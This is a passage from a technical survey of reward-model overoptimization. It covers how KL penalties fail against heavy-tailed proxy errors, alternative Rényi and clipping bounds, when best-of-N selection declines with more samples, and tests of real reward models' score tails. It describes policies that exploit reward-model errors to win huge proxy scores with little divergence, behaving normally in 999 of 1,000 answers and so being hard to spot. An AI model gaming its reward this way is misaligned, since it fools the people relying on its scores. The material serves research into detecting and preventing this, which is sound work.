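The counterexample also suggests that even if good plans are easier to evaluate, an optimizer may still choose a worse one. For example, if it chooses between formal proofs and informal arguments, and judges rate the arguments less reliably, an overrated argument can beat a correct proof. Evaluating proofs accurately helps most if the optimizer considers only proofs.

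Designers might instead subtract a fixed penalty from the scores of outputs on which judges disagree, but this only raises the threshold at which worthless outputs become as likely to pass as good ones. A penalty of 2 on the worthless outputs raises that threshold from 2 to 4, and above 4 they are still more likely to pass. Collecting more ratings works better if the judges' errors are independent. Averaging four ratings of each worthless output then halves the spread of its error, from 2 to 1. This makes the noise the same for both kinds of output, so the good ones are more likely to pass at every threshold.

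## Training with a KL penalty when errors are heavy-tailed

Unlike selection, training with a KL penalty changes the system that produces the outputs, so as to maximize E[U] − β · KL(π‖π₀). *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early paper on this method, uses the penalty partly to keep the policy in "the range where r is valid", where r is the learned reward. The reward model was trained on outputs like those of the reference policy π₀, so its errors should be small on similar outputs. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still presents the penalty as protection against policies that exploit reward-model errors.

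*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that some recent methods for training reasoning models omit the KL penalty so that the policy can move farther from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty worked like early stopping. It made the policy stop sooner, but policies that had moved the same distance had the same true score with or without the penalty.

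Kwa and colleagues proved that a KL penalty can't contain heavy-tailed reward errors.

### A large gain for almost no divergence

They prove in Theorem 1 that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution whose mean is as high as we like and whose KL divergence from the original is as small as we like.

To construct such a distribution, the proof fixes a number c and a high threshold t. It multiplies the probabilities of all values above t by the same factor, chosen so that they sum to c/t, and scales down the other probabilities so that the total stays 1.

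Suppose the proxy score exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for any x above 1, so its mean is 1.5. Let t = 10,000 and c = 10.

- Scores above 10,000 had a probability of 10⁻¹² and now have a probability of 1/1,000, so each is a billion times as likely as before.
- These scores average 15,000, so the mean score rises by about 15,000/1,000 = 15.
- The KL divergence is 0.001 · log(10⁹) + 0.999 · log(0.999), or about 0.02 nats.

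Turning a fair coin into one that always lands heads gives a KL divergence about 35 times that of the new policy. The new policy's divergence is low because KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the policy's outputs. The logarithm of a billion is only about 21, and a ratio that large occurs in only one of every 1,000 outputs.

The chi-squared divergence has no logarithm, so it comes to 0.001 × 10⁹, or a million. The table shows the results for other thresholds with c fixed at 10.

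| Threshold t | New chance of a score above t | Gain in mean score | KL divergence (nats) | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10 | 14.8 | 1.06 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 15.0 | 0.15 | 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 15.0 | 0.02 | 1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 15.0 | 0.0003 | 100 million |

Raising the threshold reduces the KL divergence needed for the same gain but increases the chi-squared divergence, so a limit on chi-squared divergence blocks the shift. With a limit of 9, for instance, the mean score can rise by at most three standard deviations, which is 2.6 here.

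The general proof has to show that the gain is at least c in the limit and that the cost vanishes:

- Values above t average more than t, so giving them a probability of c/t adds more than c to the mean. We must subtract what they contributed before the shift, but this goes to zero as t grows because the original mean is finite.
- The KL cost is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(X > t)), where X has the original distribution. For a heavy tail, P(X > t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every positive a. The logarithm is then below at, so the cost is below ac. Since a can be as small as we like, the cost goes to zero.

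The number c was arbitrary, so the gain can be as large as we like too.

The argument fails for light-tailed errors. If errors follow an exponential distribution with rate 1, log(1/P(X > t)) equals t, so a gain of c requires a KL divergence of about c nats, however high the threshold t is. If errors follow a standard normal distribution, the required divergence is about ct/2 nats, which increases with the threshold.

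### From scores to language models

A language model can influence its score only through the text it writes. It adds one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reward model scores the finished text. Theorem 3 extends the construction to any decision process in which each action leads to one fixed next state and the return depends only on the final state. Language models fit this description because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same longer text.

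The proof constructs a new distribution over complete texts by multiplying the probability of each text that scores above t by one factor and that of every other text by another. Texts with the same score keep their relative probabilities, so the divergence between the old and new distributions equals the divergence between their distributions over scores. A policy can produce the new distribution by choosing each token with that distribution's conditional probability, given the text so far. The divergence for a whole text is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so the average per token is no larger than the total.

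In the example, the resulting model behaves like the reference model in 999 answers out of 1,000, so someone who reads 100 of its answers has about a 90% chance of seeing nothing unusual.

### What happens to true utility

If true utility V has light tails, a small KL divergence can't change its mean by much. Kwa and colleagues prove this as Theorem 2, and Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a numerical limit. If the tails of V are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then

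|change in E[V]| ≤ σ · √(2 · KL).

At 0.02 nats, expected V can rise or fall by at most 0.2σ.

*Post-Training at the Edge of Detectability* (2026) gives a short derivation. For any positive λ, a standard inequality limits the gain in expected V to

(1/λ) · { log E_π₀[e^(λ(V − m))] + KL },

where m is the mean of V under the reference policy. With normal-like tails, the logarithm is at most λ²σ²/2, and choosing the best λ gives the limit above. For a heavy-tailed quantity, the average of the exponential is infinite for every λ, so the inequality sets no limit at all.

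Together, these results imply that if V is light-tailed but errors make the proxy score heavy-tailed, there are policies whose expected proxy score goes to infinity while their KL divergence goes to zero (Corollary 1). Their expected true utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. This holds even if the error depends on V, because a small divergence alone keeps E[V] near its value under the reference policy.

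If V is also heavy-tailed, even that protection disappears. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum post that presents the same results, says that expected V could then fall to minus infinity.

### Light-tailed errors

Theorem 4 shows that if V and the error X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then the expected V of the optimal policy rises without limit as β falls.

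Since U = V + X, the optimal policy's weighting factor splits in two:

e^(U/β) = e^(V/β) · e^(X/β).

When V and X are independent, the second factor changes the distribution of X and leaves the distribution of V alone. V therefore ends up with the distribution it would have if the optimizer had maximized V itself with the same β. Each extra unit of V multiplies an outcome's weight by e^(1/β), which grows without limit as β falls, so expected V does too, as it did under selection with normal errors. (The last step of Kwa and colleagues' own proof assumes the limit it is meant to establish, but the factorization avoids this problem.)

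For example, let V be standard normal and the error X be normal with variance 4. At β = 0.5, expected V is 2 and expected X is 8. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 10 nats, 8 of which come from raising the error. Optimizing V directly would reach the same expected V with a divergence of only 2 nats.

Independence between error and true utility is essential here. Take the earlier case in which half of all outputs are good (V = 1) with an error spread of 1, and half are worthless (V = 0) with a spread of 2. Both groups have normally distributed errors. Expected V is 0.50 before training. As β decreases, expected V peaks at 0.54 when β = 3, returns to 0.50 at β = 1.5 and falls to 0.02 at β = 0.5. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence between error and true utility also explains why Gao and colleagues saw true scores fall under hard optimization.

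The theorem also requires slightly lighter tails than its wording suggests. Exponential errors count as light-tailed, but with rate 1 the average of e^(X/β) is infinite once β is 1 or less, and no optimal policy exists. Raising the expected error by one unit adds about one nat of KL divergence, so when the penalty per nat is less than one unit of score, moving farther from the base policy always improves the penalized objective. If V is standard normal, expected V under the optimal policy is 1/β, which approaches 1 as β falls towards 1. Selection with exponential errors levels off at the same value.

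When errors are heavy-tailed, no policy is optimal at any β. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) gives the highest achievable value of the penalized objective as β · log E_π₀[e^(U/β)], which is infinite for such errors. Raising β doesn't help. Even at β = 100, the shift in the worked example gains 15 and incurs a penalty of only 2.

### Would training find such a policy?

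The theorems show that there are policies with a very high penalized score and no gain in true utility, but they don't show that training would produce one.

In the worked example, the reference model gives an answer that scores above 10,000 once in a trillion attempts. Reinforcement learning mostly reinforces what the model has already tried, so it is unlikely to find such answers unless it can approach them gradually. A commenter on the forum post added that the extreme scores would have to appear during training, where developers could easily spot them as outliers. The authors accepted the point and now called it "difficult" rather than "impossible" to tell such a policy apart from the reference policy. They still worried about future training methods that optimize better and use rewards people can't inspect.

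A policy can exploit errors and still increase true utility, V. If β is fixed and V is standard normal and independent of the error, raising expected V from 0 to 1/β increases the penalized objective whether or not the policy exploits errors. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both the proxy score and the KL divergence would grow without limit, which could allow V to grow too.

The situation changes if developers fix the KL divergence instead of the penalty coefficient β. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* set a target for the divergence and adjusted β to reach it. According to Lambert's slides for a course on RLHF, each adjustment changed β by at most 2%, and developers have since returned to a small fixed β or no penalty.

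When KL divergence is capped, the more of it a system uses to exploit errors, the less it has left for improving its answers. Kwa and colleagues consider a system that can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits errors and how extreme those errors are. Making the errors more extreme raises its proxy score but also increases KL divergence, which the system can offset by exploiting errors less often or by lowering quality. They argue that lowering quality reduces the proxy score much less than exploiting errors less often does, so they think expected V would probably end up near its starting level.

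In the worked example, producing more answers that score above 10,000 raises the expected score by more than 500 per nat. Raising the mean of a standard normal V from 0 to m takes m²/2 nats, so once the mean reaches m, further improvement adds only 1/m per nat. Beyond m = 0.002, exploiting errors raises the score more per nat than improving quality does. The system therefore barely improves quality, even though it would have improved it under a fixed β.

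### Bounding the reward

Since the problem comes from extreme scores, one remedy is to bound the reward, but Kwa and colleagues show that it matters where the bound is applied. If developers apply a bounded function to the expected score and subtract a KL penalty from the result, a policy that exploits heavy-tailed errors can bring the bounded term close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence from the reference policy. Only reducing the KL divergence can then improve the objective, so every nearly optimal policy stays close to the reference policy and has about the same expected V.

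Bounding each output's score prevents catastrophic Goodhart in their sense. If scores are capped at 10, the shift in the worked example gains less than 0.01 instead of 15. The forum post also suggests capping how much more likely any action can become, as quantilizers do.

Clipping still requires a good choice of limit, and developers would need to know something about the errors to make it. If scores above t all count as t, then as β approaches zero the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to outputs that score at least t. This is the same as selecting at threshold t. In the earlier case with a standard normal V and a power-law error, clipping at 3 therefore gives an expected V of 1.28, and clipping at 10 gives 0.31.

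Clipping also does harm when true utility has heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent whose profits and losses are sometimes enormous. Suppose a trade earns 2 with probability 99% and loses 1,000 otherwise. It loses about 8 on average, but if the reward can't go below −10, its average reward is 1.88 and the agent will take it. By contrast, researchers who train agents on Atari video games often clip each change in score to between −1 and 1, which Kwa and colleagues cite as a case where changing the reward doesn't necessarily do harm.

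### Bounds for heavier tails

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Generalization for RLHF and SGLD*, looked for guarantees that survive some heavy tails. They assume that the chance of a score larger than x in absolute value is at most

2 · e^(−(x/K)^θ)

for some scale K. With θ = 2 the tails are like those of a normal distribution, and with θ = 1 they are like those of an exponential one. Values of θ below 1 allow heavier tails. Power laws are heavier still, so the assumption excludes the 1/x³ example.

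For θ below 1, no bound based on KL divergence alone is possible. If the chance of a score above x is e^(−√x), which corresponds to θ = 0.5, the shift with t = 10,000 and c = 10 still raises the mean by 10 for only 0.09 nats. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for training therefore uses the Rényi divergence,

D_α(π‖π₀) = (1/(α−1)) · log Σ π₀(y) · (π(y)/π₀(y))^α,

with α above 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes the KL divergence. At α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²), which is 86 nats for the same shift.

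They proved that for any policy,

proxy gain ≤ C · { 2^(1/θ) · [D_α(π‖π₀) + B]^(1/θ) + 2 },

where C measures the scale of the scores under the reference policy and B depends only on α and θ. A fixed limit on the Rényi divergence therefore limits how far the proxy score can rise. The bound is loose for small changes, since it stays above 2C even if the policy doesn't change at all. It also limits only the proxy gain, so it doesn't guarantee that true utility improves.

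The optimal policy under a Rényi limit gives extreme scores much less weight than the one under a KL penalty. At α = 2, the Rényi policy multiplies each output's original probability by a factor proportional to how far its score exceeds a cut-off, and gives outputs below the cut-off zero probability. An output whose score exceeds the cut-off by 100 gets 100 times the factor of one whose score exceeds it by 1. With a KL penalty and β = 1, it would get e^99 times the factor.

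Best-of-N is less vulnerable than training with a KL penalty because it can't make any output more than N times as likely. Its Rényi divergence is at most about log N, so Zhang and colleagues' bound on the proxy gain grows in proportion to (log N)^(1/θ). In the case with θ = 0.5, the expected top score is about 29 with 100 draws and 97 with 10,000. With the 1/x³ power law, which the bound doesn't cover, the top score grows much faster, roughly as the cube root of N.

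Zhang and colleagues also compared the penalties on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. They used a small reward model as the proxy and a stronger one as a stand-in for true utility. To create heavy tails, they raised the size of each proxy score to the power of 6, 8 or 10, which preserves the ranking of the outputs. With a KL penalty, the stronger model's score rose at first and then collapsed while the proxy score generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, the stronger model's score typically rose and then levelled off.

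They found a similar pattern when they trained a model to find token strings, often nonsensical, that a reward model scores very highly. With a KL penalty, the score from a second reward model eventually fell, but with Rényi penalties of order 2 and 4 it levelled off.

Zhang and colleagues used β = 1 throughout, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the type of penalty. For any given policy, the Rényi divergence never decreases as α rises, so the same β penalizes that policy at least as strongly at higher α. Some of the added stability may come from this stronger penalty.

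## Choosing how many samples to draw in best-of-N selection

Training with a KL penalty can fail because a few outputs have enormous scores. Best-of-N uses only the ranking of the candidates, so its result depends on the average quality of outputs at each rank.

### True utility by position

Let u again be an output's position in the ranking by proxy score, from 0 to 1, and let Q(u) be the average true utility of outputs at that position. We can then work out V_N, the expected true utility of the winner among N candidates:

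- A candidate at position u wins if the other N − 1 all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1).
- Positions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so any one candidate contributes ∫ Q(u) · u^(N−1) du.
- There are N candidates, so the total is

V_N = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) used this representation in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* before Gui and colleagues based their analysis on it.

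Suppose the proxy ranks the bottom 99% of outputs perfectly, with Q(u) = u, but the 1% it scores highest have a true utility of 0. A single draw has an expected true utility of 0.49. The expected utility rises to 0.81 with 9 or 10 draws, then falls to 0.51 with 64 and 0.08 with 256.

Gui and colleagues also derived the value of one more draw:

V_(N+1) − V_N = ∫ u^N · (1 − u) dQ(u).

An extra candidate changes the result only if it beats the current winner. The factor u^N · (1 − u) is the probability that the best of the first N draws is below position u and the next draw is above it. This probability is greatest at u = N/(N+1), so the effect of the hundredth draw depends mostly on how Q changes around the 99th percentile.

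If Q never falls, this integral is never negative, so more draws never lower the average true value V_N. More generally, V_N can't have more turning points than Q. If Q rises to a single peak and then falls, V_N also has at most one peak, so it is safe to stop as soon as an extra draw no longer raises V_N.

V_N can have more than one turning point when Q does, contrary to Khalaf and colleagues' claim that it has at most one for any bounded true utility. Suppose outputs are worth 1 if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and 0 otherwise. V_N rises to 0.61 at N = 3, falls to 0.05 at N = 45 and climbs above 0.99 by N = 5,000. Stopping at the first decline would miss the later improvement.

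### Noise and bounded utility

Gui and colleagues applied these results to bounded true utility with an independent error. As N grows, V_N behaves as it does under selection with a rising threshold. It approaches the maximum true utility with normal errors, levels off with Laplace errors (which have exponential tails on both sides), and returns to the average with power-law errors.

Suppose half of all outputs are good (V = 1) and half are worthless (V = 0). To reach a given high score, a good output needs an error one unit smaller than a worthless output does. With Laplace errors of scale 1, the smaller error is e times as likely as the larger one, however high the score. The odds that a high-scoring output is good are therefore e to 1, a probability of about 73%. The table compares this with a standard normal error and with a Student's t error whose tail falls as 1/x³.

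| Proxy score | Chance of being good, normal error | Laplace error | Student's t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82% | 73% | 75% |
| 3 | 92% | 73% | 75% |
| 5 | 99% | 73% | 68% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 60% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 51% |

If errors are normal or Laplace, drawing more samples never reduces V_N, whatever the distribution of true utility. Gui and colleagues proved this for every log-concave error distribution, meaning one whose log density never curves upward. For any other error distribution they consider, some two-valued true utility makes Q fall somewhere.

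The best N can be small when errors have heavy tails. For the same mix of outputs, half good and half worthless, Gui and colleagues calculated a best N of 5 when the error's tail falls as 1/x, 11 when it falls as 1/x³, and 22 to 24 when it falls as 1/x⁵. Tripling the scale of the error hardly changed these results.

They then simulated 162 combinations of three distributions of true utility, nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and true utility. Each simulation used 20,000 sets of up to 512 candidates. Of the 54 combinations with uniformly distributed true utility, 24 showed a clear decline, 20 were still at their best with 512 candidates, and 10 levelled off or were inconclusive. The four heaviest-tailed errors produced all 24 declines, one at each of the six correlations for each error.

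A higher correlation delayed the decline but did not prevent it. With the heaviest tail, the best N rose from 12 at a correlation of 0.5 to 32 at 0.95, and the later fall in V_N shrank from 0.50 to 0.30. With the lightest power-law tail, which falls as 1/x³⁰, V_N was still rising at N = 512, although the theory implies it must eventually return to the average.

### Why a test can't certify a larger N

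Suppose two proxies have the same Q except in the top fraction δ of positions. The winner comes from that region with probability 1 − (1 − δ)^N, so the two values of V_N differ by at most that probability times the range of true utility. If the top 1 in 10,000 outputs are faulty, the difference is at most 2.5% of the range at N = 256, but it can reach 63% at N = 10,000.

A proxy may improve results steadily in a best-of-N test with a pool of 256 outputs per prompt and still fail at larger N. Gui and colleagues proved that for any pool size and any margin of error, some other Q gives the same results to within that margin up to that size, but eventually returns V_N to the average as N grows. Mixing a tiny share of heavy-tailed errors into normally distributed ones is enough to cause this. Gui and colleagues advise against extrapolating a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

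### Evidence from real reward models

Gui and colleagues also had a language model generate 256 answers to each of the 500 competition mathematics problems in MATH-500 and each of 1,319 easier problems. Four reward models scored the same answers, once with the question and once without it. The share of correct selections showed a statistically clear decline in only one of the 16 combinations of reward model, problem set, and scoring method. When the Tulu-3 8B reward model scored MATH-500 answers without the questions, the share peaked at N = 4 and fell by 0.06 by N = 256.

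Removing the question also changed the reward model's input format, because the answer then appeared as the user's message. To separate the two effects, the researchers kept the usual format and replaced the question with a placeholder or the question from a different problem.

| Input to the reward model | Ranking accuracy | Excess correctness in the top 1% | Best N tested | Fall by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
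| Question and answer | 74% | +0.054 | 64 | 0.005, not significant |
| Answer alone | 58% | −0.031 | 4 | 0.060 |
| Placeholder and answer | 70% | +0.049 | 96 | 0.008, not significant |
| Wrong question and answer | 61% | +0.023 | 16 | 0.010, not significant |

With the wrong question, ranking accuracy was almost as low as with the answer alone, but the top 1% of answers were still better than average and there was no clear decline. The missing question therefore can't be the whole explanation, and the change of format may have contributed.

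The researchers then examined public data with 32 responses per prompt on five tasks, scored by 13 reward models. In 59 of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top-scored eighth of responses were at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions were all on a Python programming task. With one of those six reward models, Eurus-RM-7B, selection worked best at N = 2 and lost 0.059 in correctness by N = 32. With three others, including one with 340 billion parameters, selection clearly hurt and a single draw was best.

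The top-scoring incorrect programs looked polished. They were about 13% longer than other incorrect programs and more likely to be valid code with documentation. The result also depended on which model wrote the programs. Eurus-RM-7B's top choices were better than average among programs from Llama 3 8B but worse than average among those from Claude 3 Haiku.

### An audit that sets a limit on N

Gui and colleagues turned the analysis into a test that designers can run before choosing N. In the public data it works as follows:

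1. Mark all 32 responses to each prompt as correct or incorrect, and split the prompts into two halves.
2. In one half, rank each prompt's responses by proxy score. Subtract the share of all 32 that are correct from the share of the top four that are correct, and average the result over prompts.
3. If this excess is positive or zero, keep N = 32. If it is negative, calculate the expected correctness for several smaller values of N and choose the best as the cap.
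4. Compare the cap with N = 32 on the other half of the prompts. Then swap the halves and repeat.

Step 3 doesn't require new samples. If we draw N of the K responses without replacement, the response ranked jth from the bottom wins when it is drawn and the other N − 1 all come from the j − 1 below it. This has probability C(j−1, N−1)/C(K, N), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Multiplying each response's correctness by its probability of winning and summing over all K responses gives the expected correctness for any N up to K.

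Splitting the data matters because the best cap in one sample may look good by luck. In 9 of the 130 half-samples, a cap chosen on one half clearly helped on the other. Given one case where the cap helped and one where it didn't, the excess in the top four correctly identifies the riskier case 98% of the time. Ordinary ranking accuracy does so 97% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. But measuring the top of the ranking has the advantage of also indicating which values of N are at risk.

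Applying the caps raised correctness by 0.9 percentage points on average across the 65 combinations, and by 9.2 points in the six with a negative excess. Soft best-of-N, which picks a candidate at random but gives higher-scoring ones a higher probability, did about as well when tuned on the same data.

### Competition between right and wrong answers

When every answer is either right or wrong, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) uses this comparison to predict when more draws will help.

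With two draws, the ranking matters only if one answer is right and the other is wrong. Best-of-2 therefore beats a single draw exactly when a right answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time. This fits the six programming cases above, where the four reward models with ranking accuracy below 50% did best at N = 1 and the two slightly above 50% did best at N = 2.

With many draws, the upper tails decide the result. The largest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is roughly μ + σ · √(2 log n). If right answers have a higher mean score but wrong answers have a larger spread, right answers tend to win at first and wrong answers eventually overtake them, as with noise that is greatest on worthless outputs. Setting the two maxima equal gives the turnover point

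n* = exp( (mean gap)² / (2 · (spread gap)²) ).

n* is very sensitive to the spread gap. With a mean gap of 1, n* is about 270,000 for a spread gap of 0.2, about 260 for 0.3, and 23 for 0.4.

Yano and colleagues describe n* as an approximate crossover, not the exact best N. The difference can be large. If half of all answers are right and the two spreads are 1.0 and 1.3, the success rate peaks at about 71% with 15 to 20 draws and has already fallen to 65% by 260 draws. The formula for n* also leaves out the share of answers that are right.

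The formula can also be used to stop sampling early without labels. After at least 32 draws, the method fits two normal distributions to the scores and treats the one with the higher mean as the scores of right answers. Sampling stops if the other distribution has the larger spread and the number of draws has reached the estimated n*. In tests with a reward model that often showed a decline, this method raised accuracy on the problems where the decline occurred and used fewer samples. It can mislead if the scores don't form two such distributions, or if wrong answers score higher on average.

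### Rules that change how the winner is chosen

HedgeTune, from Khalaf and colleagues, uses a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true utilities to estimate Q, then searches for the N at which the derivative of V_N is zero. If Q changes direction more than once, there can be several solutions. In the earlier example with valuable outputs in the top 0.1%, one solution is near the local peak at N = 3 and another is near the minimum at N = 45. HedgeTune can also tune soft best-of-N. In a test where the researchers reversed the proxy's ranking in the top 5% of responses, tuned soft selection gave about 10% higher true utility than ordinary best-of-N from about 50 draws onward.

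Other rules aim to make a large N safe. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, began with a bound on the regret of best-of-N. For true utility between 0 and 1, if N is large enough, the regret is at most a constant times

coverage · log(1/ε_rms)/N + √N · ε_rms.

Here ε_rms is the square root of the proxy's mean squared error under the reference policy. Coverage measures how rare good outputs are. For example, if the best policy always returns an output that the reference policy produces once in 50 attempts, coverage is 50. The first term falls as N grows because a larger sample is more likely to include a good output. The second term rises because best-of-N can make an output up to N times as likely, which can multiply the mean squared error by N.

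Even with the best N, the regret of best-of-N can be on the order of ε_rms^(2/3). Huang and colleagues' alternative, inference-time pessimism, reduces this to the order of ε_rms when coverage is moderate, and they proved that no method can do fundamentally better. At ε_rms = 0.01, the two rates are about 0.046 and 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Their method gives each output a weight of (U − λ)/β if its score U exceeds a cut-off λ, and zero otherwise. It uses N draws to find the cut-off at which the average weight is 1, then accepts each candidate with probability proportional to its weight. This approximates the best policy under a chi-squared penalty. In Wahi's five-output example with β = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.58, and the method returns c 72% of the time, d 24% and e 4%. Expected true utility is 0.75, which is higher than best-of-N reaches at any N. Drawing more samples only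 brings the method closer to this value.

The guarantee holds for every sufficiently large N, but the best β depends on coverage and ε_rms, which designers may not know. True utility can still decline as N grows if it starts above the guaranteed level. In one test on school mathematics problems with a weak reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 draws reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the base model, while pessimism with a well-chosen β raised it by 0.9%. With two stronger reward models, both methods raised accuracy by 12% to 13%.

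The method in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts its degree of caution for each prompt. It scales the scores so that the maximum is 1, then estimates how many responses score close to 1. If few do, it strongly favors the highest scores, almost like best-of-N. If many do, it moves toward the weights that inference-time pessimism uses. Hsu and colleagues call the second case heavy-tailed, which is not the usual sense of the term. They proved a regret bound, but it contains the proxy's unknown error. In their tests on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and human preferences, the method improved on rules with a fixed degree of caution.

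Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalize responses that look unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. Its prediction error tends to be larger on unfamiliar responses, so they subtract a multiple of this error from the proxy score before selecting a response. The method needs prompts and sampled responses but no labels.

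On school mathematics problems, best-of-N accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. With the penalty for unusual responses, it peaked at 82.6% and fell only to 81.1%. On a varied set of hard reasoning tasks, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 1.7% to 11.0%, but choosing the least unusual response without the reward model gave 22.1%. Yu and colleagues proved an advantage over best-of-N only in a simplified linear model. The penalty also depends on bad responses looking unusual, so it might miss polished but incorrect programs like those in Gui and colleagues' data.

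| Method | What designers must know | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Audit and cap | Which outputs in a test pool are correct | A held-out estimate, only up to the pool size |
| HedgeTune | True utility for a sample of outputs | The best N if Q has a single peak and the estimate is accurate |
| Early stopping by tail competition | Scores that form two roughly normal groups | An approximate crossover point |
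| Inference-time pessimism | Coverage and average error, to choose β | A regret bound for every large enough N |
| Best-of-Tails | Scores with a known maximum | A regret bound that contains the unknown error |
| Novelty penalty | Typical responses and the reward model's features | An improvement in a simplified linear model |

Methods that use only the scores would treat two reward models identically if both produced the same distribution of scores, even if the top-scoring samples were right under one and wrong under the other. This limitation applies to Best-of-Tails, early stopping by tail competition, and inference-time pessimism with a fixed β. In Gui and colleagues' public data, the spread of the top scores was a worse guide than chance to where a cap would help. They didn't test Best-of-Tails or inference-time pessimism because the data lacked information that those methods need.

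## Measuring the errors of real reward models

Whether hard optimization of a reward model raises true utility V depends on the tail of the model's errors and on how those errors relate to V. Both are hard to measure because nobody can observe V directly for most outputs. Researchers have therefore examined the tail of the score U, or used a stronger reward model or an answer key as a stand-in for V.

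### How to test a tail

The simplest test is to score a large sample of texts and look at the highest scores. Text that the language model itself generates, known as an on-policy sample, is more relevant than easily produced strings of random tokens, because the theorems about KL penalties concern text from the reference policy.

A probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values that a sample of the same size from a chosen distribution would typically contain. If the scores follow that distribution, the points lie on a straight line. An upward bend at the high end means that the scores have a heavier tail than the chosen distribution, and a downward bend means that they have a lighter one. The exponential distribution is a useful comparison because it marks the boundary between light and heavy tails.

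The Hill estimator looks for a power law. It takes the k highest scores, divides each by c, the next score below them, and averages the logarithms:

H = (1/k) · Σ log(x/c).

If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x^a, H is close to 1/a for any cut-off c, so it stays near 0.33 for the 1/x³ power law. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, H falls from 0.17 at a cut-off of 5 to 0.09 at 10, and keeps falling toward zero as the cut-off rises. A stable H over many values of k therefore suggests a power law, and drift is evidence against one.

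A drifting reading can also come from some heavy-tailed distributions, such as the log-normal. The reading also depends on where zero falls on the scale, which is arbitrary for a reward model. In the power-law case, adding 10 to every score lowers the reading for scores originally above 10 from 0.33 to 0.19.

Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimator is noisy with fewer than 50 samples. Their own estimates varied widely across 500 prompts, although those estimates don't measure heavy tails in the usual sense.

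Sampling also misses rare events. A sample of 30,000 texts has about a 3% chance of including a kind of output that appears once in a million texts. Researchers can instead run an automated search that repeatedly alters a text to raise its score. The search shows how high scores can go, but researchers have to calculate separately how likely the reference policy is to produce such a text.

### Two open reward models in 2024

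Kwa and colleagues applied these tests to two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens with each model. They also used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat.

The OpenAssistant model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for the chatbot's text, for which the Hill estimate never settled on a value. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate stayed near 0.20 over part of its range but fluctuated elsewhere. A steady 0.20 would indicate a power law of about 1/x⁵. Kwa and colleagues gave this case less weight because a chatbot is a more realistic starting point than a policy that writes random tokens.

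The highest-scoring text that their search found for Starling scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for the chatbot's own text. The chatbot's probability of writing it was about e^(−1340). Suppose a policy returned this text 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like the chatbot:

- Its average score would rise by 0.01 × (2.24 + 0.33), or about 0.03.
- Its KL divergence from the chatbot would be about 0.01 × (1,340 − 4.6), or 13 nats.

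Best-of-N would need more than a million draws to reach 13 nats. Kwa and colleagues note that ordinary selection would gain far more for the same divergence. In the earlier power-law example, a gain of 15 took only 0.02 nats. Here, a text this improbable would need a score of about 1,300 to gain even one unit of score per nat.

This calculation covers only one text. The search may have missed high-scoring texts that the chatbot is much more likely to write, so exploiting the reward model could take less divergence than estimated.

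A light-tailed score U suggests a light-tailed error X, because a heavy-tailed X would normally make U heavy-tailed too. The exception is when the true value V is also heavy-tailed and its extremes cancel those of X. Kwa and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, but it would be serious if a few outputs did enormous harm and the reward model scored them like ordinary ones. For example, an output with V = −1,000 and U = 0 has an error of +1,000 that can't be seen from its score.

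### True reward that rises and then falls

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured true reward during optimization, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They used most of the labels to train proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked how the 6-billion-parameter model scored its answers.

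The true score rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the true score starts at zero, these formulas fit the results:

- for best-of-N, V = d · (α − β·d)
- for reinforcement learning, V = d · (α − β·log d).

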